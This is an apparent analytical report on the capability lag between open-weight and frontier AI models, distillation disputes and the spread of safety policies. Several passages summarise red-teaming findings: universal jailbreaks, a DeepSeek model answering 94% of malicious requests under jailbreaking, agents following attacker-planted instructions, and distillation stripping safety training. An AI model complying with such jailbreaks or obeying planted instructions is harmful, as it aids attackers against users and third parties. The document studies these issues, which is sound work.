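AISI also tested whether models could carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks by themselves. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model for cybersecurity even when it was new.

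AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months from these results. It had estimated six to ten months from its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper at the developers' list prices, but AISI ran them through other providers, so the true costs may differ.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, per narrow task | $15.17 | $6.12 |
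| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, per narrow task | $12.50 | $0.28 |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, per network run | about $85 | about $46 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, per network run | about $85 | $1.19 |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they are weak evidence about the hardest tasks. GLM-5.2 is about 2.5 times cheaper on these tasks, which is close to what the general fall in prices would produce in four months. V4 Pro is 45 times cheaper, which is far outside that trend.

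AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacked the security skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them. It also warns that the lag might not hold for the larger jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

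A test of Kimi K3 soon afterwards supported that warning. In July UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. On a set of 41 software flaws, the leading models achieved the most serious kind of exploit 20 times on average and K3 never did. Yet Cloutier and colleagues thought K3 might outscore Claude Fable 5 on their general tests. The institutes' assessment was preliminary because K3's hosting limited which tests they could run, and it did not estimate the lag in months.

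Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". If they are right, the lag for this capability was between three and five months, because K3 was still clearly short of that level 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues discussed it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter controls on Chinese developers, so it has some interest in stressing how capable GLM-5.3 is. GLM-5.3 could also be similar to Mythos Preview without being equally capable.

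Barry's October estimate puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, a longer lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that this means GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the top closed models did six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before October is March or April, around when Mythos Preview was announced, so the two accounts may differ mainly in whether they count from GLM-5.3's release or from the day of the analysis. When Epoch AI introduced its cybersecurity index in June, the index drew on about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits, so it could miss differences in other parts of an attack.

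### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's comparison is the best evidence that the lag has shrunk, because the same institute tested both generations of models. But it covers only cybersecurity and only two of the newer models. Using other people's data, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had also described the general gap as narrowing over two years, to between four and eight months.

Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, and a study of 17 tests found that the gap had been growing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. But R1 was an unusually close follower, so a series that starts with it is likely to show the gap widening, while one that starts a month earlier, with DeepSeek V3, is likely to show it narrowing. Analysts also disagree about how close R1 was. In the study of 17 tests, it matched several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months, whereas Cloutier and colleagues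 say that open models closed the gap only with an updated R1, after 8.5 months. This evidence doesn't show with much confidence whether general lags have shrunk or grown since early 2025.

A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. The 8-point gap Epoch AI reported in May was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. In the autumn, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the same index, 8 points above the 166 scored by Fable 5.1, which was released ten weeks earlier (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the frontier keeps moving that fast, a follower four months behind will be further behind in ability than it was in the spring.

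### Models that labs have not released

Epoch AI acknowledges that its four-month estimate may understate the true gap because labs hold some models back. If the leading lab held a model back for as long as Claude Fable 5, an estimated 114 days, the gap would be nearly eight months, minus the follower's own release delay.

CAISI tested Mythos Preview, a withheld model, alongside models that anyone could use, which gives a rare chance to see how far ahead it was.

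| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 57% | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Security puzzles (CTF Archive) | 66% | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 80% | 61% | 78% | 42% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 93% | 91% | 96% | 91% |

The withheld model was far ahead at building exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend by Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at rewriting programs and better at security puzzles and science questions. So a lab's unreleased model can be well ahead in the one skill that worries the lab while a rival's public model matches it in other skills. This is only one model, however, and Anthropic chose to let outsiders test it.

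The value of the hidden months depends on who can use them. Anthropic's researchers could study Mythos from the day it existed. A company that needed to repair its software could start only when Anthropic gave it access, so it had less than Anthropic's full lead to prepare.

### Gaps among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The leading labs' models are usually much closer to each other than to the open models. In February 2026, their best models on Epoch AI's index were Claude Opus 4.6 with 155.3, GPT-5.3-Codex with 155.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 156.6. Kimi K2.5, the best open model, had 148.2. The three American models came out within two weeks of each other, and their scores differed by less than the margin of error.

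The calculation used for the open models' lag can also measure the labs' leads over each other. OpenAI passed Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 after 23 days, and Anthropic passed GPT-5.2 with Opus 4.6 after 56. Google took the lead with Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later, and OpenAI passed it two weeks after that. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, Anthropic and OpenAI together released a model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, so either lab's lead over the other rarely has time to grow.

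The gaps have not always been so small. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 came within a fraction of a point in November, but Anthropic didn't score higher until February, six months after GPT-5. The November difference was not statistically meaningful, so three and a half months is the fairer figure, but even that is close to the lag Epoch AI now finds for open models. Cloutier and colleagues say that in the reasoning era Anthropic was turning Claude into the standard tool for programmers rather than competing for the top of the leaderboards, and its income grew enormously. A lab can evidently trail by months on a general index and still lead in the work that customers pay for.

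Open models have sometimes been as close to the leading labs as those labs were to each other. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 57, and the best open models 54. Google and Anthropic were therefore three points from both OpenAI and the open models. Willison reports that in October Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which each scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. That result probably overstates Kimi's ability, because open models do much better on public tests than on private ones, but it still weakens any claim that the leading labs are in a separate tier on every measure.

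Anthropic may be four to eight months ahead of the open models in a dangerous skill, counting unreleased work, and only weeks ahead of OpenAI or Google.

The main estimates of the open models' lag differ in these ways:

| Measure | Date | Lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months | Averages over very different periods |
| General index, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | Followers may train for its public tests |
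| Nine public tests | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months | Developers reported some of the scores themselves |
| Eight private tests | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months | Poor hosting of open models may inflate the gap |
| Five subject areas, DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | May 2026 | 8 months | One open model |
| Narrow security tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months | Two open models, tested before any had matched Mythos Preview |
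| Simulated networks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | July 2026 | Almost 7 months | Few networks and no active defenders |
| Tests of agents (Cloutier and colleagues) | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months | Hand-picked tests and starting models |
| Cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | May depend heavily on skill at building exploits |
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days | One index, and only released models |

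## How distillation and copying keep followers close

Judging by compute alone, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget should be about seven months behind, but the best open models trail by about four. The leaders' own releases may explain part of the difference. Once a lab releases a model, competitors know what is possible, can try to work out how the lab did it, and can train their own models on the released model's answers. If this saves followers much time, a leading lab shortens its own lead whenever it releases a model.

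### Inventing, copying and learning from the leader's model

Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on what the leaders' models produce. Each closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

Followers probably don't stay close through their own inventions. Scarce compute does encourage efficiency, and DeepSeek invented one method that reduces the memory a model needs while running and another that simplifies reinforcement learning. A lab with small training runs also risks less by trying an untested idea, because it loses less if the idea fails. But finding out whether an idea works at scale takes compute, which the leaders have. They also pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google, which both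 have plenty of compute, developed modern language models and the first reasoning models.

Copying saves a follower some research. Staff change jobs, researchers gossip, and outsiders can reconstruct a method from hints. Knowing that something can be done also helps. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with little public information about how it worked. According to Epoch AI, the copy scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original, and may have used half the compute.

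However, the leaders copy too. Epoch AI heard that Anthropic had built its own reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If the rumour is true, the fastest copier was another leading lab. A follower that publishes its weights and methods is also easier to copy than a leader that publishes neither. And even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't learn everything they need from others.

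That leaves distillation, which Epoch AI finds the most convincing of the three explanations for how these developers could stay close.

### How distillation works

In the original method, from 2015, a "student" model learns from all the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to the next token. After the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and other tokens the rest. Training adjusts the student to reduce

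L = −Σ p_teacher(x) × log p_student(x)

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. L is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so the student also learns that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake than Paris.

Companies that sell access to a closed model don't reveal enough for this, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The customer gets text. The sum then shrinks to a single term, −log p_student(x*), where x* is the token the teacher actually wrote. Each token teaches the student less, but the student can still learn a great deal from enough of them. People now use "distillation" mostly for this weaker version, which works roughly as follows:

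1. The follower collects questions and tasks in the areas where it wants to improve.
2. The stronger model answers them, preferably showing its reasoning.
3. The follower throws out wrong or poor answers.
4. It trains its own model, which has already been through pre-training, to predict the remaining text.
5. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through its own trial and error.

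The follower can also use the stronger model to write new tasks or grade answers. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the dataset for the fourth step usually has around a million prompts, and thinks that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the student has to generate its own attempts. This takes most of the computing power, and another company's model can't do it for the student.

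Much distillation is routine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, counts distillation as authorised when a company distils its own model or an open model whose licence allows it. Labs make many of their small, cheap models this way. In adversarial distillation, the distiller gets a model's outputs through covert or indirect access, often in breach of the developer's terms.

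Many practices fall between the two. The terms for Claude and GPT generally forbid using the models to build competing ones, but Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the companies have seldom enforced this. The Olmo models he helped build at the research institute Ai2 learned from both open and closed models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

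For this reason Lambert dislikes the phrase "distillation attack". He agrees that labs should stop people from extracting information a service is meant to hide, but he would call that jailbreaking or abuse. He fears the phrase will make a standard research technique sound criminal, and that American academics and small companies will suffer most from whatever laws follow.

### How much it helps

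The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek's R1. Training on about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, was enough to transfer much of its ability to Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI gives these results:

| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
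| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better than guessing on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. A follower can therefore get one narrow skill with very little compute, but these results don't show that it can copy everything a frontier model does.

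There is less evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Ai2 built it, so it can account for at most that sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

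From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. The formula for catching up shows roughly how much time that saves. Suppose again that efficiency improves 10-fold a year and compute grows 5-fold. If distillation makes a follower's compute go three times as far, its lag falls from seven months to just under four. If it goes five times as far, the lag falls to about two months. These lags are close to the open models' average and to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days. The agreement may be luck, because most of the inputs are guesses, but it means distillation needn't be extraordinarily powerful to explain how close the followers are.

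### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic said it had traced each campaign to the company responsible with high confidence, and that the three had targeted Claude's best skills, including coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

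Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model. This bears directly on whether releases shorten a lead, because a competitor began learning from the new model at almost the same time as Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports larger numbers and describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. It gives no new count for MiniMax or the seventh company, SenseTime.

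| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

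These are one company's allegations against its competitors. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank's study from October, notes that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's earlier counts. Exchanges also vary in how much training data they provide. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, gave the customers its replies, and kept at least some of those replies for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

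Even the February numbers amount to a lot of text. Epoch AI assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange and estimates about 100 billion tokens for MiniMax. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 and estimates 150 to 400 billion for MiniMax and Moonshot together. Olmo 3's comparable dataset had 20 billion, and the Qwen models trained on R1's outputs used about 4 billion. But 100 billion tokens is less than 1% of the text used to pre-train a model like R1, so a follower still has to build most of the model itself.

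Chinese commentators have rejected the accusations as self-serving. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Their newspaper, the state-run Global Times, had received no comment from Alibaba by publication. In a memo, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai described what it saw as an American effort to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that by September the Chinese government was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI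 models.

These replies deal mostly with motive and whether distillation is normal. They don't address the charge that fraudulent accounts were used, which would be wrong even if every lab distilled its rivals' models. Whether distillation amounts to theft is less clear. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that it doesn't, because distillers never get the model's weights or code, and anyone with an account can see ordinary answers. He allowed in July that the case would be different if distillers obtained complete hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they had. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained it.

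### The dispute over its effect

In February, Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. The other two companies' larger datasets could meaningfully improve their post-training, but he did not consider them crucial. Using a teacher's answers to improve a student model is a research problem, and students sometimes get worse. Developers of fully open models have had trouble using the strongest models as teachers and have often done better with a smaller one. Lambert later concluded that distillation was becoming less important as reinforcement learning contributed more to the final result.

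The NSA, CISA and FBI take nearly the opposite view. In a joint advisory (2026), the three American agencies call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

Lambert considers that unlikely because Moonshot launched K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's general release. Anthropic's September report gives the agencies little support on this point. It mentions only one distillation case involving Anthropic's strongest class of models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was Zhipu's. The agencies may have other information, but they are careless about dates. They list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

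Sokhansanj offers a different reason for doubt. DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet its models are among China's best. The first half of that argument is out of date now that the count has reached 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks. But those exchanges took place in July, so they can't explain the quality of V4 Pro, which DeepSeek had released in April.

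By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the American lead over China shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 when R1 came out, then grew to 9 by November 2025. SCSP points out that such figures can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. The best available guess is still that distillation gives a several-fold saving, which is too small to be the followers' whole strategy but large enough to account for months of their progress.

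### Why safeguards can stay behind

Some of the protection around a closed model comes from software that checks requests and answers, and from staff who can close accounts. A follower copies neither, because neither is in the model's answers it trains on. The model's own training to refuse harmful requests shows up only when somebody makes such a request, so a follower that asks a million questions about programming and mathematics gets helpful answers and hardly any refusals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models distilled for coding can keep the skill while learning little, if any, of the original's safety training.

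Refusing dangerous questions may also offer less protection than it seems to. Anthropic reports from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or computer security even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. General reasoning carries over from one subject to another. Anthropic gives no figures for this and has an interest in the conclusion, but better reasoning is unlikely to help only with harmless tasks.

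Distillation can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained small "student" models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to make them safer. Attempts to get around o1-mini's safeguards succeeded 3.1% of the time. For one student, Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 5.7% before training to 8.3% after, and every other student got worse too. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found similar damage from distillation on harmless tasks. The students became more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests.

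So a student may lose safeguards it already had, as well as fail to acquire the teacher's. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts 10.5% of the time, up from 4.9% for comparable models without this training. But in one privacy test, the distilled models did better, leaking personal information 5% of the time, down from 22%.

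A teacher model can also pass on traits that nobody was trying to copy. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on a 2025 discovery that a student can pick up a teacher's hidden tendencies from unrelated data. A follower might therefore inherit some of Claude's caution or some of its flaws. But in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) kept the capability gains while greatly reducing the transfer of a preference for a certain animal, which they used as a stand-in for an unwanted trait.

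Two of these experiments adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and the models with published sizes were far smaller than Kimi K3. The experiments therefore support only the limited conclusion that safeguards don't reliably transfer with capabilities. A follower can still train its own model to refuse dangerous requests, but it has to choose to do so and pay for the training.

### The dilemma of release

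A lab that wants to keep its lead could sell its best model only to customers it trusts, or to nobody. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public, so restricting a model seems to protect that model.

Protecting the capability is harder. Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers called similar to Mythos Preview, within five months of that model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to collect training data on computer security from Claude Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then got the data from the best model of another American lab, whose safeguards it judged to be weaker, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. A lab that withholds or guards its model bears the whole burden of doing so, but the benefit depends on what its rivals sell.

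The most obvious cost is losing the extra income from the newest models. Anthropic could offer those models only inside its own applications, where copying may be harder, but Lambert doubts that any leading lab will soon risk giving up its API. Companies that build products on Anthropic's API could move to OpenAI or Google.

Outside researchers would also see less. Lambert thinks Google probably began hiding its Gemini models' reasoning, which some prominent early research had relied on, because it feared distillation. The American agencies now recommend that labs subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. A safety researcher who sends thousands of similar prompts to test a model can look much like a distiller, and might unknowingly publish results based on altered answers. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that honest users also use every technique it describes,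 which makes it hard for labs to avoid mistaking researchers for distillers.

Withholding a model also weakens the race to the top. A lab can publish its safety policy without selling anything, but rivals are more likely to copy safeguards that have held up in use by millions of customers without ruining the product. Fable's security safeguards are an example, and they also frustrated Zhipu. Releasing a model with strong protection around its most dangerous skills therefore gives up less than withholding it, but does little to stop followers from learning general reasoning.

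### If the leaders stopped releasing, or slowed down

If all the leading labs kept training better models but released none of them, followers could no longer learn from the newest ones. If distillation makes a follower's compute three times as effective, losing it would lengthen the lag from about four months to about seven. The lag would grow gradually, because followers could still learn from models already on sale and from each other's open weights.

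Kevin Xu, in the newsletter Interconnected, also expects the loss of distillation to be only a temporary setback. He thinks it would hurt independent labs most, because large technology companies have valuable data of their own, such as Xiaomi's device data and ByteDance's video data. Lambert reports Xu's argument that companies relying on distillation may never learn the techniques needed to lead. If so, cutting them off could extend the United States' lead for a while but make them stronger competitors later by forcing them to learn those techniques.

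Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which also depends on tighter chip controls. It cites an estimate that the controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. For an elevenfold advantage, the formula gives a lag of about seven months if compute grows 5-fold a year on both sides, and about twelve months if the follower's compute stops growing. Most of the longer lead would thus have to come from the chip controls. Anthropic adds that the controls would also hinder distillation, since training on another model's answers still takes a lot of compute.

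A slowdown in development itself would have a different effect. Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website in July that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or ahead of it. That is a little too strong, because a distilled model can surpass the model it learned from. Lambert recalls that a version of Claude Sonnet once surpassed the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. But Sonnet also drew on all of Anthropic's other research, and a follower with a tenth of the compute would find it much harder to overtake the model it distills from.

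If every leading American lab stopped improving its models but kept selling them, a follower of this sort would catch up in about four months. With no better models to learn from, it would then need about three more months to make up for the lost help before it could move ahead. If chip controls kept its compute from growing, it would need about a year in all. These figures come from the same rough assumptions as before, and followers would take longer if much of their yearly gain in efficiency also depends on the leaders' data. Anthropic would gain none of this time by stopping alone, because OpenAI and Google are within weeks of it and don't need Claude to train their models.

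## Whether safety practices spread along with capabilities

A company that trains its model on a leading model's answers copies much of that model's capability but little of its safety behavior, so the new model has safeguards only if the company decides to build them. The argument for leading assumes that a safety-focused lab can influence that decision by example. There is some evidence of this among a handful of American companies, but much less among the mostly Chinese companies that make cheap near-frontier models.

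### How a practice could reach a rival

Published safety methods spread most widely because anyone can read them, but a developer that releases its model's weights can't use them all. As UK AISI explains, monitoring, banning users and running classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) all require control over access to the model. Open-weight developers such as Moonshot therefore can't copy much of what protects Claude Fable. They can still train their models to refuse some requests, or leave dangerous material out of the training data.

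Recruitment, the channel Amodei describes most fully, can put pressure on OpenAI and Google but hardly on Z.ai in Beijing.

Customers mostly reward safeguards that protect them. A company that lets an AI agent read its email wants the agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in a message. It gains nothing when the agent refuses to help a stranger attack someone else, and such refusals can hinder its own security staff. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking the model when it worked as an agent, and none succeeded, but the model never refused in ten tasks that involved building software exploits. Z.ai may have had other reasons, but a developer that responded only to customer demand would probably produce a similar model.

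Reputation matters to a developer that wants foreign customers or fears foreign governments. A country's laws can bind any company that sells there, provided they cover what the company does and are enforced.

### The spread of scaling policies

Amodei's favourite example is the responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. It assigns models to AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels biologists use for dangerous germs, and attaches safeguards to each. Anthropic promised to test models for specified dangerous abilities. If a model had the abilities that define a level, Anthropic would put that level's safeguards in place before releasing it, or pause if it couldn't. The third level covers models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic first used that level's safeguards in May 2025, for Claude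 Opus 4.

Other developers published similar documents:

| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | The first international AI summit had just taken place in Britain |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | The second summit, in Seoul, opened four days later |
| Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI (a draft) | February 2025 | about 17 | The deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul |
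| Shanghai AI Lab | July 2025 | 22 | China's main AI conference |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four levels of risk, and OpenAI promised to release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" at which it would consider stronger protection. Both policies resemble Anthropic's closely enough that some copying is likely.

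Governments then turned the practice into law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, asks signatories with the most capable models for a similar framework and gives them a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

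As the documents multiplied, some of their promises got weaker. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it said it would do so publicly and only if the change didn't meaningfully add to the risk. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it released version 3.0 of its policy in early 2026, and the Future of Life Institute has asked it to reverse this "walk-back".

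Other labs weakened their safety practices before Anthropic did, which is the opposite of the order we would expect if a leader's example were the main force. Anthropic also pointed to what its rivals were doing when it explained its decision. Weaker practices can spread between labs, just as stronger ones can, and a safety-focused lab can adopt them too.

SB 53 would not have prevented any of these changes. It requires a company to publish a policy and follow it, but the company can rewrite the policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law doesn't require a pause at any level of danger.

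Having a policy also doesn't guarantee good safeguards. In the Future of Life Institute's summer assessment, the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Its previous *AI Safety Index* (2025) had rated companies' practices below the standard of the EU code. When the testing group FAR.AI examined Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, it turned up universal jailbreaks by the hundred, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Universal jailbreaks are ways of phrasing requests that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects. Google competes with Anthropic for staff and customers and has had a framework since 2024. If the example of safety-focused labs doesn't produce robust safeguards at Google, it is unlikely to do so at companies that feel less of that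 competitive pressure.

### What would have happened without Anthropic

OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have published something like a scaling policy anyway, though later. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, was already promoting the idea and advised Anthropic on its policy. In May 2023, four months before Anthropic's policy, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere had jointly proposed that developers test for extreme risks and let the results guide training and release. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit that November, and OpenAI announced its preparedness team the week before it.

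The dates in the table also suggest that governments were responsible for much of the spread of safety practices. Four companies published their policies in the same month because they had agreed to a deadline. The deadline explains the timing without a race to the top, although Anthropic's policy may have helped officials see what to ask for.

Anthropic's distinctive contribution was to adopt a safety policy first. A non-profit can draft such a policy but can't adopt it on a company's behalf, and officials find it easier to ask for something that one company is already doing. A reasonable guess is that Anthropic led its closest rivals to adopt similar policies some months earlier than they otherwise would have, and made the early versions more demanding. Nobody can confirm this, because we can't observe the industry without Anthropic. If the company hadn't existed, its founders might have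 stayed at OpenAI and argued for the same policy there.

Whatever the size of the effect, Anthropic achieved it while its models were behind OpenAI's. It needed to be a serious developer whose promises required it to give something up. This supports developing models close to the frontier much more than it supports being first.

### The safety record of the Chinese followers

Three figures come up repeatedly in arguments about Chinese developers, and each has a different origin.

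Anthropic reported in its May 2026 paper on competition with China that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic uses these figures to argue for keeping China behind in AI, so it has an interest in Chinese labs looking less careful.

The figure also measures only what developers publish, and some test without publishing. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025, citing an anonymous source, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models' ability to replicate themselves and carry out cyberattacks but had not released the results. CAICT, a government-affiliated institute, also tests Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a July 2025 round that covered 15 models from three companies. CAICT's tests have found serious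 risks, but most of the published results don't identify the model. The developer and the government may therefore know about a failing that customers and job candidates never hear of. This protects companies from embarrassment, but it also removes the public comparison that a race to the top depends on.

The most quoted figure comes from CAISI, which found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI published these results with a statement from the Commerce Secretary about American dominance, so the presentation was political, but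 the gap between 94% and 8% is far too large to explain by presentation.

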